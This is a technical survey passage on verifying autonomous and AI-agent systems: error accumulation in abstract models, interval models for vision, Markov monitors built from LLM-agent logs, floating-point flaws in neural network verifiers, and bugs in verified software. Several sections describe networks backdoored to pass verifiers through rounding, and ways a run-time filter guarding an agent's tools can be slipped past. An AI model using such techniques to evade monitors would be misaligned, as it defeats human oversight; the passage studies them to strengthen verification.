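To preserve the bound, the probabilities have to match at each step. For each detailed state and action, adding up the probabilities of all next states that match the same abstract state gives a distribution over abstract states. The abstract model must allow this distribution, either through one of its actions or through a random choice among them. If this holds for every detailed state and action, and bad detailed states match only bad abstract states, the bound carries over by induction on T. But measured probabilities are never exact, so the engineer also needs to know how much an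 error at each step can change the final figure.

### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose a model M and a detailed system D have the same states, and that for every state and action their next-state distributions are at most ε apart. A coupling argument, which runs the two side by side under the same policy, limits the difference between their risks:

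1. Start both in the same state.
2. While they are in the same state, draw their next states together. Two distributions at distance ε overlap in a share 1 − ε of their probability, so one can draw the same state for both with probability at least 1 − ε. Each still follows its own distribution.
3. After T steps, the two runs are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)^T.

Only runs that have separated can differ in whether they reached a bad state. The chances of reaching one within T steps therefore differ by at most

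1 − (1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1000, this is about 0.63. An engineer who has proved a bound of 0.0001 for M can conclude from this argument only that D's risk is below about 0.63.

This formula gives the tightest bound possible without further information. If the robot never enters the staff area in the model, but in reality has a 0.001 chance at each step of sliding down the ramp into it, its risk over 1000 steps is exactly 1 − 0.999^1000. Keeping the added risk over 1000 steps to one in ten thousand requires an ε of about one in ten million. Showing with 95% confidence that an unmodelled step is no more likely than that takes about 30 million observations from the same state with no such step.

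The formula is pessimistic when most errors are harmless. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to the logs of AI agents, gives a finer estimate for small changes. Each changed transition contributes the product of three numbers: the expected number of visits to its starting state, the change in its probability, and the chance of eventual success from the state it leads to. The sum of these products approximates the change in the overall chance of success. An error in a rarely visited state therefore has little effect, unless success depends heavily on what happens there. The paper recommends using this calculation to decide which changes need a new test, not to replace testing.

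### Misses that occur together

Suppose a crash requires three missed detections in a row, and each detection fails with probability 0.1. If the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1³ = 0.001. The probability rises to 0.1 if the misses always occur together, for example because the same glare affects all three images.

A model that assumes misses are independent can have the right average miss rate and still be wrong by a factor of 100. The coupling argument does not justify using such a model, because it requires the error to be at most ε whatever has happened so far. If misses are fully correlated, a second miss is certain after the first, but the model gives it probability 0.1, so the true ε is 0.9.

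Partial correlation is nearly as bad. Suppose the light is poor 10% of the time and stays the same for all three images. The camera misses 90% of people in poor light and about 1.1% in good light, so the average miss rate is again 10%. The chance of three misses is then about 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.073, or 73 times what it would be if the misses were independent.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves the general inequality for repeated runs of an agent that share a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task. If a run succeeds with average probability R, then all k runs succeed with probability at least R^k, and at least one succeeds with probability at most 1 − (1 − R)^k. The second bound also applies to redundant sensors, since a shared fault makes it less likely that at least one detects the person. The paper suggests measuring how often all k runs succeed and comparing the result with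 R^k. An engineer can likewise compare the frequency of triple misses with the cube of the miss rate.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each probability. At each step, the checker uses the distribution within these ranges that makes failure most likely. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the result is an upper bound on the real system's probability of failure. This extends over-approximation from possible steps to their probabilities.

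If a camera misses 10 people in 100 tests, a standard 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 0.049 to 0.176. The checker would then calculate that the chance of three misses in a row is no more than 0.176³, or about 0.0055. This bound accounts for the small sample but not for the light, which is probably poor after one miss. The chance of another miss is then about 0.81, far outside the interval.

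The engineer can fix this by adding the light to the state and estimating a separate interval for each condition. If they cannot observe the light, the interval has to extend to 0.9. The bound then rises to 0.9³ = 0.73, which is valid but too high to be useful.

### Verifying and validating a vision system

In earlier work on camera-guided systems, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the neural network with a set of possible estimates for each situation. The researchers chose the largest sets that kept the rest of the system safe, and used a program checker to confirm its safety. They then measured how often the real network's estimates fell inside the sets. For a simulated lane-keeping car and a simulated farm robot, the match exceeded 90% in some conditions and was poor in others. Even at 90%, if mismatches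 are independent, only 12% of runs stay inside the sets for 20 steps. The safety proof does not cover the other runs, although they need not end in a crash.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use an interval model and then test whether it fits a new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. *Abstraction.* Divide the state space into tiles. In each tile, collect many of the network's estimates and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each estimate. The control program and the physics are known, so the tool computes which tiles the system can enter next.
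2. *Verification.* Use a probabilistic model checker to find the lowest chance of success that the interval model allows. This is 1 − β.
3. *Validation.* Collect data in the new environment. For each tile, start from a uniform prior over the possible distributions, update it with the data, and compute the probability that the true distribution fits the intervals. This is 1 − γ for that tile.

The guarantee contains one probability inside another. For the original environment it is

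Pr over training data [ Pr over runs (success) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability concerns the system's runs, and the outer one concerns the data used to build the model. With α = 0.05 and 1 − β = 0.69, the procedure produces a false claim for at most 5% of possible training sets, and when the claim is true, at least 69% of runs succeed. For a new environment, 1 − α is replaced by 1 − γ, a degree of belief, after seeing the new data, that the old model still fits.

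In the first case study, an agent starts at (0, 0) and has 100 steps to come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) without hitting barriers at x = 12 and y = 12. It knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy. Peper and colleagues divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from (0, 0) and 84% from (7.5, 7.5).

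To validate the method, they collected 1000 runs in each test environment. In four data sets from the unchanged environment, every run succeeded, and the median of 1 − γ over the tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten other data sets, they shifted the estimates by 2.45 to 3 units. Success rates fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the median was zero in all ten. They left out smaller shifts because they could not clearly label them as inside or outside the model. The test therefore shows that the method recognises large changes, but it does not show how the method handles borderline cases, where an engineer would need it most.

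The second case study was Mountain Car, in which one neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images and another drives. The model had 1008 tiles, with 100 images for each. The guaranteed chance of reaching the hilltop within 200 steps was 99.91% from two reported states, position 0.2 with velocity 0.07 and position 0.3 with velocity 0.06. The goal is at 0.45 and the maximum velocity is 0.07, so the car needs only three or four steps from either state. The result does not cover building up speed in the valley, which is the hard part of the task.

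A low guaranteed chance of success may be due more to a coarse grid than to a dangerous system. In a separate test on the waypoint task, reducing the tile width from 1 to 0.5 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 99.98%, while the median of 1 − γ fell from 0.46 to 0.41. Choosing α involves a similar trade-off. A smaller α widens the intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fit them, but the guaranteed chance of success falls.

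Several details make the guarantee weaker than the formula suggests:

- The printed algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within a tile, but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles and a 5% allowance for each, up to 29 tiles on average could have an interval that misses the true probability.
- It computes intervals only for estimates that occur in the data. An estimate with a true probability of 1% has a 13% chance of never occurring in 200 samples.
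- To find the next tiles, it tests only the corners of the current one. A neural controller may choose a different action in the middle. The model did cover every real run that Peper and colleagues checked.
- The median of 1 − γ describes a typical tile, but the theorem needs every tile to fit. Even the lowest value would be too optimistic, since two independent tiles at 0.9 both fit with probability only 0.81.

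The model also redraws the environment's random conditions at each step. Glare that lasts for several images violates this assumption, so the method can still underestimate the risk of repeated misses.

### Learned abstractions with measured errors

In Peper and colleagues' method, someone has to choose the tiles, and the number of tiles grows quickly with the number of dimensions. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) presents a method that learns the abstract states instead. It first trains a policy in the real or simulated environment. A second neural network then uses that policy's runs to learn a small MDP, a map from real states to abstract ones, and a simplified policy that works in both the small MDP and the original environment. A standard model checker can then analyse the small MDP.

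The transition loss measures the error in the small MDP's predictions. For each real state and action, it compares the distribution of the real next state, mapped into the small MDP, with the distribution that the small MDP predicts. The loss is the average total variation distance between the two, taken over the states and actions that the simplified policy encounters in the long run. It is estimated from sample runs, with a stated confidence, and used to bound the difference between the two models. The map must send states with different labels to different abstract states, so a safe state and an unsafe one are never merged.

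Their guarantees concern discounted values, in which an event t steps away counts only γ^t as much as an immediate one. (This γ is a discount factor, unrelated to Peper and colleagues' γ.) Discounting limits how much errors can accumulate. With γ = 0.99 and an error of at most 0.001 at every step, the discounted chance of reaching a bad state can be wrong by at most about 0.1, however long the run. But a crash that is certain to happen at step 1000 adds only about 0.00004 to that discounted chance. An engineer who needs a bound for the whole run has to bring γ closer to 1, which lets more error accumulate.

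A small average error can also hide a large error in a dangerous place. If the policy spends one step in a thousand near the ramp and the model is completely wrong there, that adds only 0.001 to the average. The average still gives a meaningful bound for runs that start from typical states, but not for a run that starts beside the ramp or for a new policy that goes there more often.

Delgrange returned to this problem in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. In one example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates as the policy changes and having the verifier mark such routes as uncertified. The proposal is part of a research agenda and is not yet a working method.

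### Markov chains from the logs of language-model agents

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a language-model agent's state can include the task, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls. Few such states occur twice, so nobody could estimate their transition probabilities by counting. The tools therefore combine the states into far fewer groups.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, groups situations by which of a few safety-related statements are true. In a kitchen example, the statements are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit for leaving the stove unattended has passed". ProbGuard estimates the probability of each transition by counting transitions in recorded runs. For instance, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, which gives a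 probability of 17%. During operation, it computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

If the limit is ten minutes, an agent that left the kitchen one minute ago is in the same state as one that left nine minutes ago. An agent about to return is also in the same state as one that has just received a long errand, so the chain assigns them all the same risk. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden differences can bias the estimates, and that their statistical guarantee covers only sampling error, not errors from a poor choice of states.

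They also used far less data than the guarantee requires. Estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence required between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household chains, but each had only 30. Even an error of 0.1 would be a thousand times larger than a bound of one in ten thousand.

For simulated driving, the requirement was impractical, because a car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose that at each step the car has a 0.00001 probability of moving to "collision" and the same probability of moving to "safely parked". Its chance of eventually colliding is then 1/2. If the collision probability is really 0.00002, that chance is 2/3, so an error of 0.00001 per step changes the result by 17 percentage points. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore used a weaker guarantee for driving, which treats transitions that never occurred in the data as impossible.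 This guarantee still required 185 to 1,016 runs, and they again used 30.

ProbGuard may still be a useful alarm. With a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, adding warnings to the prompt reduced unsafe runs from 41% to 14%, while task completion fell from 59% to 48%. In the driving tests, it gave a warning before every violation, but the false-alarm rate was zero when the threshold for the chance of staying safe was 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. The computed probabilities are therefore better for ranking situations by risk than for supporting a numerical guarantee.

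Later tools choose the groups automatically. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) builds a decision tree that groups logged states by the tool the agent is likely to call next. Its model treats transitions absent from the log as impossible, so it over-approximates only the recorded behaviour. The planned refinement loop would also dismiss a counterexample as spurious if the log does not support it. That counterexample may be a path the system can take but has not taken yet, whereas in ordinary counterexample-guided refinement a path is spurious only if the system cannot take it. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to help group the steps before learning a probabilistic automaton from them.

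TraceToChain, the tool described in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, groups similar steps and then applies two tests to decide whether to reject its chain model. The first checks whether the chain predicts how long successful runs take. The second checks whether the next step depends on the previous state as well as the current one. In 15 artificial data sets with such a dependence, the first test detected no problem and the second rejected the chain every time. A model can therefore predict completion times well and still have the wrong structure.

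On held-out data from seven simulated agent frameworks, TraceToChain's predicted probabilities of success within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. The data came from Markov chains with added noise, so the experiment does not show that deployed agents' logs fit such a chain.

### When the tasks or the language model change

A chain fitted to logs describes the agent on the mix of tasks in those logs. Suppose 90% of the logged steps come from easy tasks, where the agent deletes a wrong file once in 1,000 steps, and 10% come from hard tasks, where it does so once in 50 steps. The pooled probability of a wrong deletion is 0.0029 per step, or about 3% over ten steps. If the company then uses the same agent only for hard tasks, the risk over ten steps rises to about 18%.

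Replacing the language model can alter every probability in the chain and add transitions missing from the old logs. By the coupling formula, if the new model's next-step distributions differ from the old ones by 0.05, the risk over 20 steps can change by up to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. More logs from the old model do not help, since they only make the estimate of the old behaviour more precise. ProbGuard collects its runs before deployment and does not update them during monitoring.

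An engineer can treat the new language model as a new environment, collect fresh runs, and test whether the old intervals still fit, as Peper and colleagues do for cameras. Keeping a separate chain for each kind of task also prevents a change in the mix of tasks from altering the probabilities unnoticed. Monitoring during operation can catch later changes.

A more robust approach is to treat the agent's actions as choices in an MDP instead of chance events. The bound then has to hold under every policy, including that of any future language model with the same set of actions. For example, suppose a filter lets a forbidden action through with probability at most one in ten million, whatever the request and whatever has happened before. Over 1000 requests, the risk is at most one in ten thousand for every agent. It is hard to show that the filter meets this limit on every request, because its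 average error rate on old requests is weak evidence of how it will perform against an agent that finds the requests on which it fails.

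## Neural networks: from exact arithmetic to the deployed controller

A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network meets a requirement on every input in a given region. Even a correct proof may not apply to the deployed system, because the computer rounds its calculations, the network steers a physical machine, and the network acts only at intervals.

### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. For example, suppose a network correctly classifies an image of a handwritten 7. The verifier has to prove that the network also classifies as a 7 every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.01. It either proves this, finds an image that the network classifies differently, or stops without an answer.

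Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and typically replaces a negative result with zero. If we fix which neurons output zero, the network is linear, and a standard solver can check the requirement. But n neurons have up to 2^n such patterns. Verifying the requirement across all of them is NP-complete, as Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recount in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, so no known method is fast in every case.

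The best verifiers compute bounds layer by layer. For example, if a and b lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2. These bounds over-approximate the network, so they may be too loose to settle the requirement. If they are, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some requirements, including this kind of robustness.

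### Rounding and the order of addition

Most of these proofs treat weights and sums as real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after every operation. In double precision,

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0,

because the format cannot represent odd whole numbers above 2^53, which is about 9 × 10^15. If the computer subtracts first, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The order of addition therefore matters, and it varies between chips and software libraries.

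The running network can produce outputs that the exact network never produces, so it is not a refinement of the exact one. *TorchLean* (2026) notes that verifiers usually analyse an exported or recompiled copy of the network, whose meaning can depend on the software version. It addresses this problem by giving the different formats one shared definition in the proof assistant Lean.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding can make a real verifier's guarantees false. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning that in principle it always reaches a definite answer. Because rounding errors are tiny, they looked for images on which the network was almost undecided between two classes. They tested five ways of computing the same layers in the machine-learning library PyTorch. In 82 of 320 attempts, they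 found an image that changed the running network's answer although the verifier had ruled this out. On small colour photographs, failures ranged from 6 to 25 out of 32, depending on the implementation.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks in which rounding inside the verifier hid a whole region of behaviour. A supplier could use this to get a network with a backdoor certified. Slightly perturbing the weights stopped this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. They argue that verifiers should check the network as computers run it, for any order of addition.

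Even a verifier that uses more careful arithmetic can miss failures that appear only when the network is deployed. In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity planted backdoors triggered by the computing environment, such as its precision or its order of addition, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Such a network can meet the requirement in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that analyzes the exact network correctly will pass it. Testing on the developer's own machine may also miss the backdoor if the customer's machine adds numbers in a different order.

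### How far competition results can be trusted

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes how the organisers of the field's main competition handled rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a constraint. This tolerance changed the problem, so one tool could prove a requirement while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct.

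In 2026, the organisers ran every reported counterexample on one fixed version of the software. The input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output missed its constraints by at most 10^−4, the tool that reported the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise a tool that had proved the opposite. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible, but that the results still depend on the software.

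The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track and had one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such answers, and nnenum had 58. These counts can miss incorrect proofs, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance and count a proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

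### Adding rounding to the proof

One repair is to include the possible rounding error in the model. Murray does this for a fast kind of certificate. Let the margin m be the difference between the network's highest score and another class's score. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes this margin by at most L·d, where L is a fixed number called a Lipschitz constant. The exact network then keeps its answer within distance ε if, for every other class,

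m > L·ε.

A margin of 2 with L = 5 and ε = 0.3 passes, since 2 > 1.5. L usually overestimates how quickly the margin changes, but this does not always compensate for rounding. Murray found false certificates from a certifier that had been formally proved correct and computed in exact arithmetic. For the three ordinary networks, Murray found them only at distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search of ordinary test images found none at the distances people normally use.

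The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that large constants cancelled in exact arithmetic but left rounding errors, as in the sum with 10^16. The altered digit classifier was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of those approved. For the altered classifier of colour photographs, Murray refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding therefore matters most when an engineer has to certify a network from an untrusted supplier.

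A larger L cannot solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead requires

m > L·ε + D,

where D limits the effect of rounding on the margin, both at the original input and anywhere within distance ε. In the example above, D = 0.6 raises the threshold to 2.1, so the input no longer passes. The new check rejected every known false certificate.

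In single precision, the share of images that the network classified correctly and the check certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.2% for digits, but from 36% to 17% for colour photographs. Measuring the rounding error with a double-precision run of the network, instead of assuming the worst case, raised the share for photographs to 27.5%. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image networks in its standard single-precision setting.

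In half precision, Murray's check certified nothing because the error bound was too large. The relative error of one operation can reach 1/2048, and a worst-case bound grows with the number of terms in a sum. Each colour photograph has 3,072 input values, so the bound for the first layer exceeds 100%. The theory also does not cover fused operations and special hardware, whose rounding differs from the standard model. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but a separate Python program without such a proof issues the certificates.

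Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested general-purpose software verifiers on such code, using networks of up to about 170,000 parameters. According to Murray, the tools solved few of the problems.

### Quantised networks

Many companies quantise a trained network, converting it to low-precision numbers such as 8-bit integers, to make it faster and cheaper to run. This produces a different network. Suppose a controller brakes when 0.26a − 0.24b is positive. Rounding both weights to the nearest quarter gives 0.25a − 0.25b. At a = b = 1, the original controller brakes and the quantised one does not. Extending a safety proof from the original network to the quantised one therefore requires a bound on the difference between them. Without one, the quantised network needs its own proof.

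Verifying the quantised network directly is no easier in theory. Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete for linear requirements at a fixed precision. It can be harder still when the requirements are written in a richer language that can describe individual bits, and the network's exact weights and the target precision are both given as part of the problem.

Quantisation can nevertheless remove disagreements between machines, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order if no sum overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's values so that every exact result is a multiple of some step larger than twice the largest possible rounding error. Rounding to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact result on every machine.

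Quantising the verifier raises a separate problem. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents PANDA, which produces a zero-knowledge proof that a network has passed a robustness check, without revealing the network. PANDA quantises both the network and the check. The proof establishes that the quantised constraints hold, but the paper does not show that these constraints imply robustness, even for the quantised network. In the paper's experiments, PANDA's output bounds differed from those of the original check by less than 10%, which is encouraging but does not prove that the difference will always be that small.

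### From one decision to a closed loop

Suppose a verifier proves that a network brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below 10 metres. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, it is unsafe even though the proof is correct. This is an open-loop proof, which covers the network's decisions but not their effect on the car.

A closed-loop proof includes the car's motion. The usual method starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's actions, computes the states that can follow, and repeats. Errors in the bounds accumulate, so these proofs often cover only seconds of driving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that a cruise control must be safe however long the trip is.

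Their method removes the time limit by combining two proofs. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. The steps are:

1. Write a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, and prove in this logic that every controller obeying it is safe forever.
2. Derive from the envelope a formula that is true exactly when an action is permitted.
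3. Use a network verifier to prove that the network's action satisfies this formula in every state the envelope's safety proof covers.

A simple car at position p must keep p positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits any velocity with p + Tv > 0, so at p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds it permits any velocity above −20 metres per second. Until the next decision, the car stays between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so by induction its position is always positive. The verifier then only has to show that p > 0 implies p + Tv > 0 for the network's choice of v. This is an open-loop property, but proving it shows that the controlled car refines the envelope, so the envelope's safety proof applies to the car for trips of any length.

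Realistic conditions are harder to verify because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues split the condition into cases, approximate each with linear constraints, and check possible violations against the exact formula. They applied the method to a standard benchmark for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions by changing altitude. In some scenarios, they proved that the networks stay safe indefinitely. In others, the networks were unsafe, and the method listed all the regions containing counterexamples. Engineers can use this list to retrain the networks or to decide where a fallback controller should take over.

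Anyone using the method still needs to account for rounding, because its theorem treats the network as a function on real numbers. The theorem also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct, but a camera may get them wrong.

### Two networks on a highway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies this method to a simulated car following another in a single lane. Its envelope accounts for the delay between decisions. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, makes a decision every second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, and it covers another 20 metres if it waits until the next decision. If the car ahead is stationary, the envelope lets it maintain its speed only when the free distance exceeds 60 metres. At 50 metres it could still stop by braking immediately,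 but after one more second only 30 metres would remain.

The networks supplied with the case study did not match its written specification. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and so accelerate. The proof did not apply to these networks, so Prebet and colleagues trained two of their own with real braking. A verifier then listed every region in which each network could choose an action that the envelope forbids:

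| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to list them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The first network's training data rarely included a hard-braking car. When Prebet and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 runs with such a car, it crashed in 996, but adding a run-time monitor derived from the same proof prevented every crash. They trained the second network with frequent emergency braking, and it completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. This result gives 95% confidence that its crash rate is below about 0.3%, but only for starting conditions like those in the test. The verifier found the remaining failures because it also covered conditions that the test did not sample.

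The number of regions does not measure how likely a crash is, because regions may differ in size and traffic may rarely enter them. It also does not rank the two networks, because the second had to meet a requirement covering up to five cars and the first only two. Both analyses cover only a car that follows another. With more than two cars, they also assume that each car further ahead is faster than the one behind it.

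Some of the second network's simulated crashes seemed to contradict the safety proof, because the car crashed even if it braked immediately. This happened in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking front car. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator, which advanced time in steps. The crashes disappeared with shorter steps. For example, a simulator that updates the position using the speed at the start of each step overestimates braking distance. For the car above, it gives 41 metres instead of 40 at ten steps per second, and 40.1 at 100 steps per second.

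### What happens between samples

Time steps can also hide a real violation. Suppose the mobile robot checks its position once a second and must stay out of the staff area. At one check it is 0.2 metres outside the boundary, moving towards it at 2 metres per second and accelerating away from it at 4 metres per second squared. After t seconds, its distance from the boundary is

p(t) = 0.2 − 2t + 2t².

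At the next check, p(1) = 0.2, so the robot is outside the staff area again. Halfway between the checks, p(0.5) = −0.3, so it is 0.3 metres inside. A model with one state per check satisfies "never in the staff area", but the continuous motion does not. The simple car avoids this problem because its velocity is constant between decisions, so it cannot leave the permitted area and return before the next decision.

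The repair is to require a margin at every check. Suppose the time between checks is at most T and the acceleration never exceeds A in either direction. Draw a straight line between the distances at two successive checks. The robot's actual distance can fall below this line by at most

(A/2)·t·(T − t),

which is largest halfway, at t = T/2, where it equals AT²/8. If the robot is more than AT²/8 from the boundary at every check, it therefore stays outside between checks as well. With A = 4 and T = 1, the margin is 0.5 metres. No smaller margin works for all motions within these limits, because the robot in the example moves exactly 0.5 metres closer between the two checks. Checking twice as often reduces the margin to 0.125 metres.

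The controller still has to look ahead, as the highway envelope does, to ensure that the robot meets the margin at the next check. T must be the longest possible interval between checks, not the average, since one late check can let the robot enter and leave unnoticed. A must also cover every surface the robot can reach. If it can accelerate at 5 metres per second squared on the ramp, the margin for one-second checks rises to 0.625 metres, and a robot that keeps only 0.5 metres away has no guarantee there.

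## From verified program to running machine

The robot that keeps 0.5 metres from the staff area relies on a program that measures the distance every second and reacts in time. An engineer can prove that the program does this, but such a proof is usually about the program's text, and the robot runs machine code. Several layers lie between the two, and each can add behaviour that the text does not allow:

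- A *compiler* translates the text into machine code and may translate it wrongly.
- The *runtime*, support code that comes with the programming language, may reserve too little memory.
- The *operating system* may refuse a request or deliver only part of a message.
- The *processor* may have a design fault, or may overheat and miscalculate.

The proof checker, the program that checked the proof, does not run on the robot. But if it accepted an invalid proof, the engineer has no guarantee.

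The trusted computing base of a proof is everything the proof assumes to be correct. It includes the specification, the proof checker and any of these layers that are unverified. "Trusted" means only that a fault in the component can break the guarantee, not that anyone has good reason to trust it. Several audits have tested verified software to find where its faults are.

### Compilers

CompCert, the verified C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program refines the source program whenever the C standard defines the source program's behavior.

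Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs, since any difference means at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently mistranslated some valid programs.

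Six such errors were found in CompCert's front end, an early stage that the proof did not cover. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true. CompCert treated both sides as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into the largest possible value, so the compiled program returned "false". Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction had room for a 16-bit number, but the model did not include this limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432. The assembler, which turns instructions into bytes, rejected it, so this failure was at least visible.

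CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to the kind of number conversion that had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues tested the new version for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the same method had found errors in the optimising stages of all the other compilers they tested.

Most software is still compiled with unverified compilers. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines the danger this poses for zkVMs, virtual machines that produce a cryptographic proof that they ran some machine code correctly. If the compiler mistranslated the program, the proof is valid but concerns the wrong program. The researchers gave an AI agent known bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and up to four hours per bug to write a Rust program that triggers it. They kept only the cases in which the compiled program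 visibly misbehaved. The agent had to check the expected output outside the compiled program, a sensible precaution because a faulty compiler may also mistranslate a check inside it.

### Bugs at the boundary of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Such systems keep data consistent across several servers even when messages arrive late or a server fails. The researchers read the code, tested it and found 16 bugs:

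| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. The code connecting the protocols to the real machine was short and looked simple, but it relied on assumptions that the machine did not meet. In Verdi, for example, a client could put special characters in a request that made the server read part of the data as another command. The proof covered what the server does with a command, but not how it splits incoming text into commands.

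One specification bug was in IronFleet's replication library, which should carry out each client request exactly once. The specification did not require this, so a version that carried out duplicate requests would also have passed verification. Because of one of the tool bugs, a prover crash counted as a successful proof.

Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An engineer with limited time for testing should therefore start at those boundaries. For a verified filter between an AI agent and its tools, one such boundary is the code that turns the agent's text into a request. If the filter parses "delete" as a file name and the tool parses it as a command, a correct filter can let a forbidden action through.

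### A library that AI agents wrote and proved

Lean-zip is a compression library that ten AI agents autonomously wrote and verified in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. According to one of its main theorems, compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an audit of the library in April 2026. The auditor had Claude fuzz it, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes and memory errors. The auditor first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude would give up early on code it knew to be verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and completed 105,823,818 executions. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two faults outside it:

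- *The Lean runtime.* To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, and it computes this sum in 64-bit arithmetic. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes for data that may be far larger, so the program can overwrite other memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.
- *The archive parser.* The code that reads the headers of ZIP files had no theorems. It asked for as much memory as the header called for, without comparing this figure with the size of the file. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

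One unchecked number in the header can trigger both faults. If the agents had proved that the parser never requests more data than the file contains, no ZIP file could have triggered the runtime fault this way.

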